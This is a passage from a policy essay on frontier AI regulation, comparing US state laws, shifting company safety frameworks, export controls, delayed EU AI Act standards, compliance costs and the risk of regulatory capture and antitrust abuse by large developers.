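Developers in the United States also have to follow the laws of several states. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want national rules instead of differing state laws, according to Axios. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can largely satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each duty. Other states' future laws are harder to predict. If ten more states each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a substantially different law in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

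Congress could end this uncertainty by preempting state laws, but its failed attempts have added to it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. His June 2026 order did not mention preemption, which had been a stated priority six months earlier (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

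A developer must therefore prepare for laws that Congress might displace before they take effect. A company that starts preparing now for the Illinois audits due in 2028 could waste its money if Congress acts in 2027, but it could miss the deadline if it waits and Congress does nothing. The House draft would preempt state laws for three years, which would only postpone the problem because developers would have to guess what the states would do afterward.

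### Company frameworks and rival releases

Self-regulatory rules have also changed suddenly. In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026, it replaced this with a looser policy. The company still publishes regular risk reports, but it now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It intends to delay a dangerous model only if it also believes it is ahead of its competitors.

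Anthropic's stated reason was that unilateral commitments make little sense while competitors press ahead. That reason applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anyone who relied on the promise had to predict both Anthropic's intentions and how fast its competitors would move.

Other frameworks openly state that a company's safeguards may depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warns in its February 2025 framework that it may not adopt some measures unless others in the field do the same.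 Anthropic's framework had a similar exception even before the company dropped its central promise.

A conditional clause is more honest than an absolute promise that the company will later abandon, and it lets the public see what could trigger a change. But it makes the company's safeguards depend on its least careful competitor. If there is a 20 per cent chance each quarter that a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, the chance of this happening within a year is 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). The real chance may well be higher, because open-weight models closely follow the leading American ones.

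OpenAI's conditions set only a rough limit on how far its standards could fall. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any filter would be more protective, so the main protection is OpenAI's own judgement that the extra risk is small. Outsiders would struggle to predict or check that judgement.

Company promises sometimes last longer than government policy. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which contained some of the same tasks as Trump's order, lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded it. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Biden administration also issued a rule in January 2025 to control exports of model weights, and the new administration abandoned it in May. A president can revoke an earlier president's order with a signature, so a developer shouldn't expect executive policy to outlast an election.

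### Too much government or too few rules

Opponents of regulation can point to the summer of 2026 as proof that governments are unpredictable, but supporters can answer that the chaos came from a lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also blames the lack of rules and calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Some people in the technology industry began to long for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

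The supporters have the better argument, but they need to refine it. The Commerce Department did act under a law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law gives officials broad powers over technology that matters to national security, but Congress didn't write it with chatbots in mind. The trouble arose because officials had broad powers and no specific rule on how to use them.

This also makes it less likely that self-regulation would keep the government from intervening. As long as officials have national security powers, a developer that follows only industry standards still faces the risk that they will use them. If there is no published rule for blocking models, officials may therefore improvise one.

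The table compares how much notice the public got of several changes. For the state laws, it counts from the governor's signature, although anyone following the bills knew about them earlier.

| Change | Announced | In force | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | About 12 months, or 9 for the amendments |
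| Yearly audits in Illinois | July 2026 | January 2028 | About 18 months |
| Anthropic's looser framework | February 2026 | February 2026 | None |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | 25 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 1 day |

The statutes gave far more notice than the executive actions or Anthropic's change of policy. But the comparison unfairly favors the statutes, because they mainly require companies to publish documents, report incidents and hire auditors. It is much easier to give 12 months' notice of a reporting duty than of a decision to block a model nobody has tested yet. The EU has also postponed some duties under its AI Act, so even a date in a statute can change.

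A law on blocking models could make the process predictable, but it could not remove all doubt about the outcome. Anthropic's proposal would let an agency act when an evaluator finds a "significant" risk of catastrophe, and developers would not know what counted as significant until the agency had decided several cases and published its reasons.

Officials could have done some of this without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a temporary export control that names the technical features the department is worried about. Every developer could then compare its next model with the same list.

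Industry standards can help with the same problem. After the dispute, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

1. How much a technique adds to what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How easily someone could turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily others could find it.

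On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would get a low score for added capability, because weaker models could do the same things. It might get a higher score for how easily others could find it, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in some code. If the Commerce Department had agreed in advance to act only above a certain overall score, Anthropic could have estimated the risk of government action before launch. Without that agreement, developers could use the scale to express how serious they consider a flaw, but not to predict how the government will respond.

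### Whether a company can bind itself

A company can make its promises more predictable by making them expensive to break. Suppose that dropping a safeguard would let a developer launch three months early and earn an extra $1.5 billion, while bad publicity would cost it $400 million in business. The developer will probably break its promise to keep the safeguard. If it had signed a contract to pay $2 billion for dropping the safeguard, keeping the promise would be more profitable.

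Such a contract needs someone on the other side who wants the safeguard to stay. Customers are a poor choice, because many would waive the penalty to get a better model sooner. Rivals are too, because they would insist on the penalty even after the safeguard had become useless. An independent body would be better, but a company would have to give it real power over its releases, which no leading developer has done.

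State law now offers a partial solution because it bars large developers from ignoring a published promise while leaving the text in place. But California gives them 30 days to publish a change, so a company may weaken a safeguard before the public learns of it.

A longer notice period would address this without telling companies what to promise. If developers had to announce any weakening of their safeguards six months before it took effect, customers could prepare, rivals could respond and legislators could decide whether to intervene. A company could commit to this voluntarily, but the same pressure that led it to want weaker safeguards would also tempt it to skip the wait. Legislators could prevent that by writing the notice period into law, with an exception for safeguards that turn out to do harm.

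Anthropic seems to have accepted that voluntary promises have limits. It called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers" four months after it gave up its promise to pause, and on the day the government lifted the export controls. Such rules would address its objection to unilateral commitments because they would bind its competitors too.

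## How fast standards can be written and revised

A rule may be perfectly predictable and still test for the wrong thing because models have improved since it was written. Supporters of self-regulation have long argued that industry can handle this pacing problem better than government. IAPP reported in 2023 that people who submitted comments to a US agency overwhelmingly expected government standards to go out of date quickly, and thought self-regulatory bodies would be more flexible. The analysis came from BBB National Programs, which runs such bodies and chose the sample of comments. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a milder version of this argument in Europe, calling for rapidly evolving industry practices combined with government oversight.

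### Drafting, revision and adoption

Speed can mean how soon someone writes the first version of a standard, how soon they can revise it, or how soon every developer follows it. A company can revise its own framework quickly, but its rivals don't have to adopt the changes. A legislature may take years to pass a law, which then binds every developer on the same day.

Suppose an industry body writes a biological test in 4 months. Four of the five leading developers adopt it at once, but the fifth holds out until month 24. A statute requiring the same test takes 16 months and then binds all five. Over the two years, the industry test covers 80 developer-months (four developers for 20 months each), and the statute covers 40 (five developers for 8 months each).

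The industry body does better if the five developers are equally risky. But a company that resists a test may be the one most likely to fail it, and the statute applies to that company 8 months sooner.

### How long real rules have taken

The table compares company policies, private standards and public rules. For the three company frameworks, it shows the time between the first and second versions.

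| Document | Who wrote it | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework | The company | September 2023 | October 2024 | 13 |
| OpenAI's safety framework | The company | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | The company | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 |
| Frontier Model Forum, from its founding to its report on biological thresholds | Industry body | July 2023 | May 2025 | 22 |
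| ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, from publication to the end of Europe's consultation on adopting it | International standards bodies | December 2023 | February 2026 | 26 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 |
| First European standard for the AI Act, from request to legal effect | European standards bodies | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 |
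| US health department rule on algorithms in medical software | Federal agency | April 2023 | January 2024 | 9 |
| California SB 53, from introduction to signature | State legislature | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 |

A company, a group of independent experts, a federal agency and a state legislature each produced one of these in about nine months. A standard from private bodies took the longest.

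The times in the table are measured from different starting points, so small gaps between them mean little. The Frontier Model Forum probably did not begin its report on the day it was founded. California took about 20 months to enact SB 53, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the earlier bill that was vetoed.

The dates show only how often companies chose to revise their frameworks, not how fast they could have. Anthropic later published two smaller revisions within two months, in March and May 2025. Still, none of the three companies initially revised its framework nearly as often as every quarter, which is how often Hassabis proposes updating an industry body's tests.

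The federal rule went through notice and comment, the ordinary US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and responds to the main points before issuing the final rule. The nine months don't include the time spent drafting the proposal. The procedure can also end with no rule. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of powerful models regularly report on their training and safety tests, but the rule was still unfinished when President Biden left office four months later.

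### The late European standards

Since 1985, European product legislation has set "essential requirements" and left technical details to private standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. This presumption of conformity works much like a safe harbour.

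The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. Most of these systems are far less capable than frontier models, but the case is still a useful test of private drafting because the technology is similar and the drafters had a deadline.

The drafters work for a joint committee that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Its members include engineers from large and small companies, researchers, consumer groups and trade unions. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

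The Commission then set a new deadline, which was August 2025 according to the Parliament's researchers and August 2026 according to the committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The committee had finished none of the requested standards by August 2025 and only one by August 2026.

In the slides, the committee blamed the complexity of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. People usually make that complaint about governments, but here it applied to a committee that had around 200 registered participants at its November 2025 meeting.

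At that point, the drafters were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the standard on risk management. They were also rewriting the cybersecurity standard because the Commission had found that the draft would not meet the act's requirements.

Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker than writing a new one, though a standard written for a particular law may fit that law better. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage their AI systems. But the European Commission concluded that it used a different concept of risk from the act's and could not satisfy the legal duty on quality management. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had also declined to write two key standards jointly with the international bodies.

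It is hard to tell how far industry members caused the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that large technology companies dominated the committee. The Commission responded with a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. But under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who said what, so outsiders cannot check whether companies delayed the drafts or helped finish them.

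In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up standards development (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft won enough support in the public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version.

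The first standard, EN 18286, was published in July 2026. It describes the procedures a company should have for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the other standards the Commission had requested, including the one on risk management, were still unfinished.

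This is not slow for a European standard. The average one takes six years, and the Commission has proposed reforms to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years might be fast enough for batteries or building materials, but a test for frontier models would be badly out of date by then.

### What the EU postponed

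In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems start only once standards and other guidance were ready, with final dates in case they never were. The date these legal duties took effect would then have depended partly on a private committee's progress. The Parliament and member state governments preferred fixed dates.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, delayed the duties for systems used in fields such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

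Public bodies are also partly responsible for the delay. The legislators justified the postponement partly by the missing standards and partly by delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

As of December 2026, the first of the postponed duties are a year away. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gives the EU more time and that the act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If the remaining standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between postponing the duties again and imposing them on companies that do not know how to meet them. Legislators can act quickly when they want to, as they did with the Omnibus, which became law eight months after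 the Commission proposed it.

The duties on developers of frontier models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. These developers had a different document to follow.

### Why the Code of Practice was quicker

Work on the EU's Code of Practice began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They published three drafts for comment between November and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025. It was ten weeks late but came out three weeks before the duties it covers began.

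The experts could decide on the wording after hearing objections, whereas the standards committee had to build a consensus, which becomes much harder as a group grows. If each member has an 80 per cent chance of accepting any given draft and everyone must agree, three members will all accept a draft 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), so they need about two drafts on average. Twelve members will all accept a draft only 7 per cent of the time (0.8¹²), so they need an average of between 14 and 15.

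Real committees do better than this because members bargain and few committees require unanimity. But the calculation helps explain why three developers might agree on a standard quickly and then slow down as more companies join. Majority voting would be faster, but an outvoted company can leave a voluntary body.

The Code was also easier to write than the high-risk standards. It applies to far fewer companies and has less legal force, since following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Only a formal standard can do that for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to European Parliament Research.

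Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adopted the Code within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the act, but it must show its compliance another way. The quickly written, voluntary Code achieved fairly wide adoption, probably because a binding law backed it.

Private drafting is therefore not fast in itself. The Code's drafters had a deadline and the authority to settle disagreements. An industry body would need both to work quickly, and a public agency could have them too.

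### How far a test falls behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

At 14 points a year, the best models can gain about 3.5 points between revisions if an industry body revises a test every quarter, and 42 points if a legislature revises it every three years. Those 42 points are more than the 36-point gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

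These figures assume that a new test is up to date on its first day. If it takes six months to write and approve, it is already 7 points behind when developers start to use it. With quarterly revisions, it would be 10.5 points behind by the time it was replaced. Shortening those six months would help more than switching from quarterly to monthly revisions.

Progress is also uneven. In the seven weeks from 5 March to 23 April 2026, the best score rose by 3.2 points, almost as much as it normally rises in a quarter. A body that revises its tests only on fixed dates could miss such a jump, so it should also be able to revise a test whenever a new model does unexpectedly well.

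The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range is wider than a quarter's progress, so the index can show that a three-year-old test is out of date but is much less useful for judging a three-month-old one.

More importantly, the index does not measure danger. It doesn't show how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory, whether its filters work or whether it tries to deceive its users. A gain of 3.5 points could leave the biological risk unchanged or take a model over the threshold.

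A single score also hides uneven progress. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities. It finds that models have passed every group of humans in scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead in fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A test of scientific knowledge may therefore need replacing long before tests of other skills.

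The size of the lag also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That length has grown roughly exponentially, so a test that is always six months old falls further behind each year in hours of work, even if it stays the same number of index points behind.

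### When speed does harm

A body that can tighten a standard in a week can loosen it just as quickly, and several companies have already weakened their frameworks or reserved the right to do so. The pressure to loosen a rule is often greatest just before a release, when a delay would hurt the company most, and a slow procedure gives outsiders time to object.

Speed can also lower the quality of a standard. A body that had to replace its tests every quarter might fall back on written questions, just as one with only 30 days to test a model might. Frequent changes also make results harder to compare. If a model scores lower than last year's model did on a different test, the new model may be safer or the new test may be harder.

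The European shortcuts carry a similar risk. If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, a flaw that a critic spots during the consultation may not be fixed until the next version, while companies rely on the flawed one. Outsiders already find the committee's work hard to follow. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are written, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing agendas and minutes would take little time, so the committee could be more open without becoming much slower.

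### A fixed duty and a changeable test

A legislature can forbid the release of models that give novices serious help in producing a pathogen, and let an agency or a supervised industry body choose the test's laboratory procedure, number of recruits and baseline. The duty could last for decades even if the test changed every few months, so the legislature can act without writing a detailed law that soon goes out of date.

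The statute should also say who can change the threshold, since changing it is more than a technical update. It could let the body tighten a test immediately but require public notice and the agency's approval before loosening one. FINRA already has a faster track for minor changes than for major ones.

It can be hard to tell which changes loosen a test. In the original trial, 22 model users and 10 searchers succeeded, so the ratio was 2.2 and the model failed. If the body switches to a harder task that only 6 model users and 4 searchers finish, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the same model passes. The body could catch this by running the old and new tests on the same models. If a model fails the old test and passes the new one, the change should go through the slower procedure unless the body can show that the old result was wrong.

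The law also needs a fallback in case the body is late. The AI Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" if adequate standards are missing, but in February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to use that power for the time being. Thomas's supervising agency could also choose whether to step in. A statute could instead make the fallback automatic, so that a simple agency test applies from a set date unless the industry body has finished its own.

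## What compliance costs and which firms gain

A test that changes every quarter stays current, but developers have to pay for each new round. Large developers can usually afford this, but critics of regulation worry that small ones cannot, and some suspect that large developers expect to benefit as a result.

### What a developer pays for

Testing is the most visible expense. For the trial with 100 novices, a developer has to pay the participants, rent a laboratory, hire supervisors and take some of its engineers off other work. It also needs people to maintain its safety framework, security to stop thieves from copying its models and, under the Illinois law, an outside auditor.

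Reporting requires staff who can act at short notice. The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously within the company and to update those employees every month, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

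While it works to comply, a developer may have a finished model that it can't sell yet. Estimates of compliance costs tend to leave out this delay because no one bills the developer for it.

### What the estimates cover

The most detailed figures for frontier developers come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank estimated the cost of complying with an early draft of the act by the European Parliament, which was stricter than the other versions under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would hire five extra people at San Francisco salaries to evaluate each model, for three months if training took 10²⁴ operations and for just over five months if it took 10²⁶. It then added a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management, and the price of an outside evaluation, which it estimated using advice from experts and figures from industries such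 as cars and medical devices.

For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the three items come to about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of the €2 billion that the think tank estimated a company would have to invest to build it. At 10²⁴ operations, the share rises to 1.34 per cent, because the investment shrinks much faster than compliance costs.

These percentages look too low. The €2 billion includes buying all the chips, which can train many models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, and compliance would be about 1.5 per cent of that. The €1.4 million may also be too low. It includes €410,000 for outside evaluation, which would leave only €4,100 for the wages, laboratory time and supervision of each participant in the trial with novices. The €1.4 million also leaves out security and any safety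 testing that developers already did. The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules, though it deliberately made some pessimistic assumptions, such as that every model would fail its first outside evaluation and need another.

The US Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule it proposed in 2024 and never finished would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered, which it expected to number between zero and 15. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, works this out as 333 hours each for 15 companies. For five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Several industry groups called the estimate far too low, and the head of a payments company suggested a cost of between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per developer.

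Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and they estimated that the first year would take between 280 and 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence, since the chatbots had no more experience of the rule than the officials did. The official method is also weak, because agencies often rely on the judgement of individual analysts. When congressional auditors reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

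There seems to be no good public estimate of what the laws in California, New York and Illinois cost developers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 deals with costs to the state, and it describes the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules as unknown. Adding the highest figure for the Commerce Department's reports to The Future Society's figure for an outside evaluation gives a very rough guess of about $1.3 million a year. Auditors could charge much more than this at first, because few organisations are qualified to do the work.

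Opponents of the EU's AI Act often use higher numbers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for a system, or up to 17 per cent of its development costs. Germany's statistical office expected compliance for a high-risk system to cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards. The German figures are for products like software that screens job applicants, not for frontier models, so they are of little use for estimating what rules would cost frontier developers. Costs of that size do matter a great deal to a start-up that sells such software.

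Industry schemes aren't necessarily cheaper than government regulation. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is about $430,000 a year for each of its 3,000 members, though large brokers pay far more than small ones. The high salaries that give an industry body its expertise also make it expensive. An AI body with 200 engineers on $1 million each would cost its dozen members an average of $17 million a year, many times the estimates for government rules. Some of that money would replace what the developers would otherwise spend on running their own tests.

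### The price of waiting

For the largest developers, delay probably costs far more than everything else in compliance. If a new model would raise Anthropic's yearly revenue of $65 billion by 10 per cent, each week of delay would cost the company $125 million in sales, and a six-week review $750 million. One day's delay would cost about $18 million, which is more than a year's fees for the industry body.

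The true loss is larger if competitors release their models on time and win some of Anthropic's customers, and smaller if every developer has to wait.

Delay can also hurt a start-up. A company with enough money for 12 months loses a quarter of that time if it waits three months for a certificate, and investors may not fund more time. A deadline for the tester would help such a company more than a lower fee.

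### A fixed cost and a small firm

Many compliance costs are roughly the same for every developer. A trial with 100 novices costs about the same whether the company has 50 employees or 5,000. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for four companies, first if the rule applies to all of them and then if it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold that California and New York use.

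| Yearly revenue | Rule for everyone | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 per cent | Nothing |
| $400 million | 2.5 per cent | Nothing |
| $600 million | 1.7 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| $5 billion | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

The exemption spares the smallest company a burden 50 times as heavy as the largest company's, and leaves the cost of compliance only to companies that can afford it. But a company that goes from earning $499 million to $501 million must pay $10 million more to comply, so it has a reason to stay small or split in two. Legislators could reduce this incentive by giving companies a year or two to comply after they cross the threshold.

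Exempting companies with low revenue also leaves a gap in safety, because a start-up with rich investors can train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Anthropic's proposed framework addresses this by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Another solution is to test every company and split the cost in proportion to revenue. If tests cost $10 million for each company, a levy of about 0.4 per cent on revenues of $5 billion and $100 million would pay for both. The larger company would pay $19.6 million and the smaller one about $400,000. The larger company would probably prefer the exemption, because under the levy it would subsidise a competitor's tests.

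### How a costly standard can pay

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule has to hurt its rivals more, so that they charge higher prices or sell less. The company can then raise its own price or win some of their customers. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs".

Suppose a large developer has 50 million subscribers and a small one has 1 million. A new standard costs each $10 million a year, which is 20 cents per subscriber for the large developer and $10 for the small one. The small developer raises its price to cover the cost. The large one might then be able to charge $1 a year more without losing customers. It would collect an extra $50 million and pay $10 million for the standard. Any price rise above 20 cents would leave it better off.

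A company that tries to ruin a rival by cutting prices loses money until the rival gives up. Raising the rival's costs through a required standard can be profitable from the first year, even if the rival stays in business. Such a standard can still be good for the public. A test that prevents epidemics could also enrich the company that proposed it, so the fact that a developer would profit from a rule does not show that the public would be better off without it.

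If the law exempts the small developer, that developer has no new cost to pass on, so the large one can't raise its price and loses $10 million. A proposal that exempts small rivals is therefore harder to explain as an attempt to drive them out of the market. The firm proposing it could still gain if the rule fell hardest on a mid-sized competitor, or on one that publishes its weights.

### Capture on both sides

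The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed most directly with railways. Supporters of government rules sometimes assume that government avoids this problem, known as regulatory capture, while supporters of self-regulation sometimes treat it as a manageable risk of industry bodies.

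Stigler's explanation depends partly on how many people share the gains and losses. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to three companies. Each company gains about $33 million and will willingly pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while each customer loses $1 and will probably never hear of it.

Recent AI policy offers some evidence for Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, such as the mild state laws, Mark Zuckerberg's call with the president and large developers' early access to the secret review framework. None of this proves capture, since a sensible legislature might also start from existing good practice, but it shows that government regulation doesn't keep the largest companies out of policymaking.

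Thomas uses this point to defend an industry body. Technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that outsiders can't see. A supervised body would replace some of that lobbying with a public process in which new companies and their investors could object to a rule before it took effect. According to Thomas, the Securities and Exchange Commission has repeatedly compared self-regulatory bodies with the alternatives and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk that they protect their members.

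This defence works for a body under real supervision. Without that supervision, the companies don't need to capture the rule-maker because they are the rule-maker, and start-ups that don't exist yet have no vote. An agency at least has to listen to other people. Stigler's argument also suggests that the least visible rules need the most watching. Voters may notice whether a government can block a dangerous model, but few will notice if a committee moves a testing threshold to a level that one company's model happens to pass.

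### Start-ups and open-weight developers

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, an adviser on technology and regulation, accuses Dario Amodei of seeking such an advantage. Miller compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process for generic drugs that is so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market. He argues that only rich companies, not a ten-person start-up, could afford independent tests and compliance with complicated rules, so customers would have to rent their models from a company like Anthropic.

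Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat". Billions is probably too high for one model in 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's training programmes and $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. But even if training costs $300 million, spending another $10 million on compliance adds about 3 per cent, which is unlikely to deter investors willing to fund the training.

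A ten-person start-up usually builds on someone else's model, and it might fine-tune that model, or train it a little further for a particular job. California and New York count the computation used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but their revenue thresholds exempt small companies from most duties. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* considers rules for fine-tuning that uses more than 15 per cent of the original computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, so such a rule would rarely apply to a small firm.

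Demis Hassabis would exempt models based on their ability, not the size of the company. A start-up with an ordinary model would pay nothing, while one with a frontier model would face the same tests as Google. An ability threshold matches the danger better than a revenue threshold does, but the body would have to decide whether to raise it over time. If it stays fixed, cheaper training will bring more small developers above it. If it rises with the best models, a start-up could release, without any test, a model as dangerous as one that caused widespread alarm a year earlier.

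Exempting small firms doesn't solve the problem that the standard poses for developers of open-weight models. If a model fails the trial with novices, its developer must add filters and prevent theft. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do both, but for one that publishes the weights, the requirement amounts to a ban on its whole way of doing business, because anyone can remove the filters and the weights are already public.

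The EU exempts open-source developers from the transparency chapter of its Code of Practice unless their model poses a systemic risk, according to the think tank interface. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line. Miller's charge is weak for most start-ups, because the rules in question don't apply to them. It is much stronger for open-weight developers near the frontier, who would lose business to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Whether that is unfair depends on whether their models really pose a systemic risk.

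### When rivals write a standard together

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing the harms and benefits to competition. A defendant that loses normally pays three times the damage it caused.

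Courts usually judge joint standards under the rule of reason because the standards can help competition. They can make it easier for customers to compare products and let a small company prove its product is safe. But members can also use a standard against a competitor, as two Supreme Court cases show.

A small company called Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. In 1971, it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller sat on a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes the safety code for boilers. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for the society to receive a question about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman drafted the answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers.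 The society gained nothing, but in 1982 the US Supreme Court held it liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

The second case concerned the pipes that protect electrical wires in buildings. These were traditionally steel, but in 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic ones in its electrical code. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal failed 394 to 390. Although the steel companies had followed the association's rules, a jury awarded damages to a maker of plastic pipe. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law.

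An AI standards body could repeat either case. An engineer from a large developer might chair the committee that decides whether a start-up's new kind of filter is adequate. Or large developers might fill a meeting with their employees to vote down a test that open-weight models could pass. The body could reduce these risks by barring experts from decisions in which they have a financial interest, publishing its reasons and limiting how many votes one company controls.

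A US law from 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts have to apply the rule of reason to their work, and a body that notifies the authorities in advance is liable only for actual damages. The law calls for open and balanced procedures, though, so a body in which three founders controlled every vote might not qualify. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part.

### Agreeing to slow down

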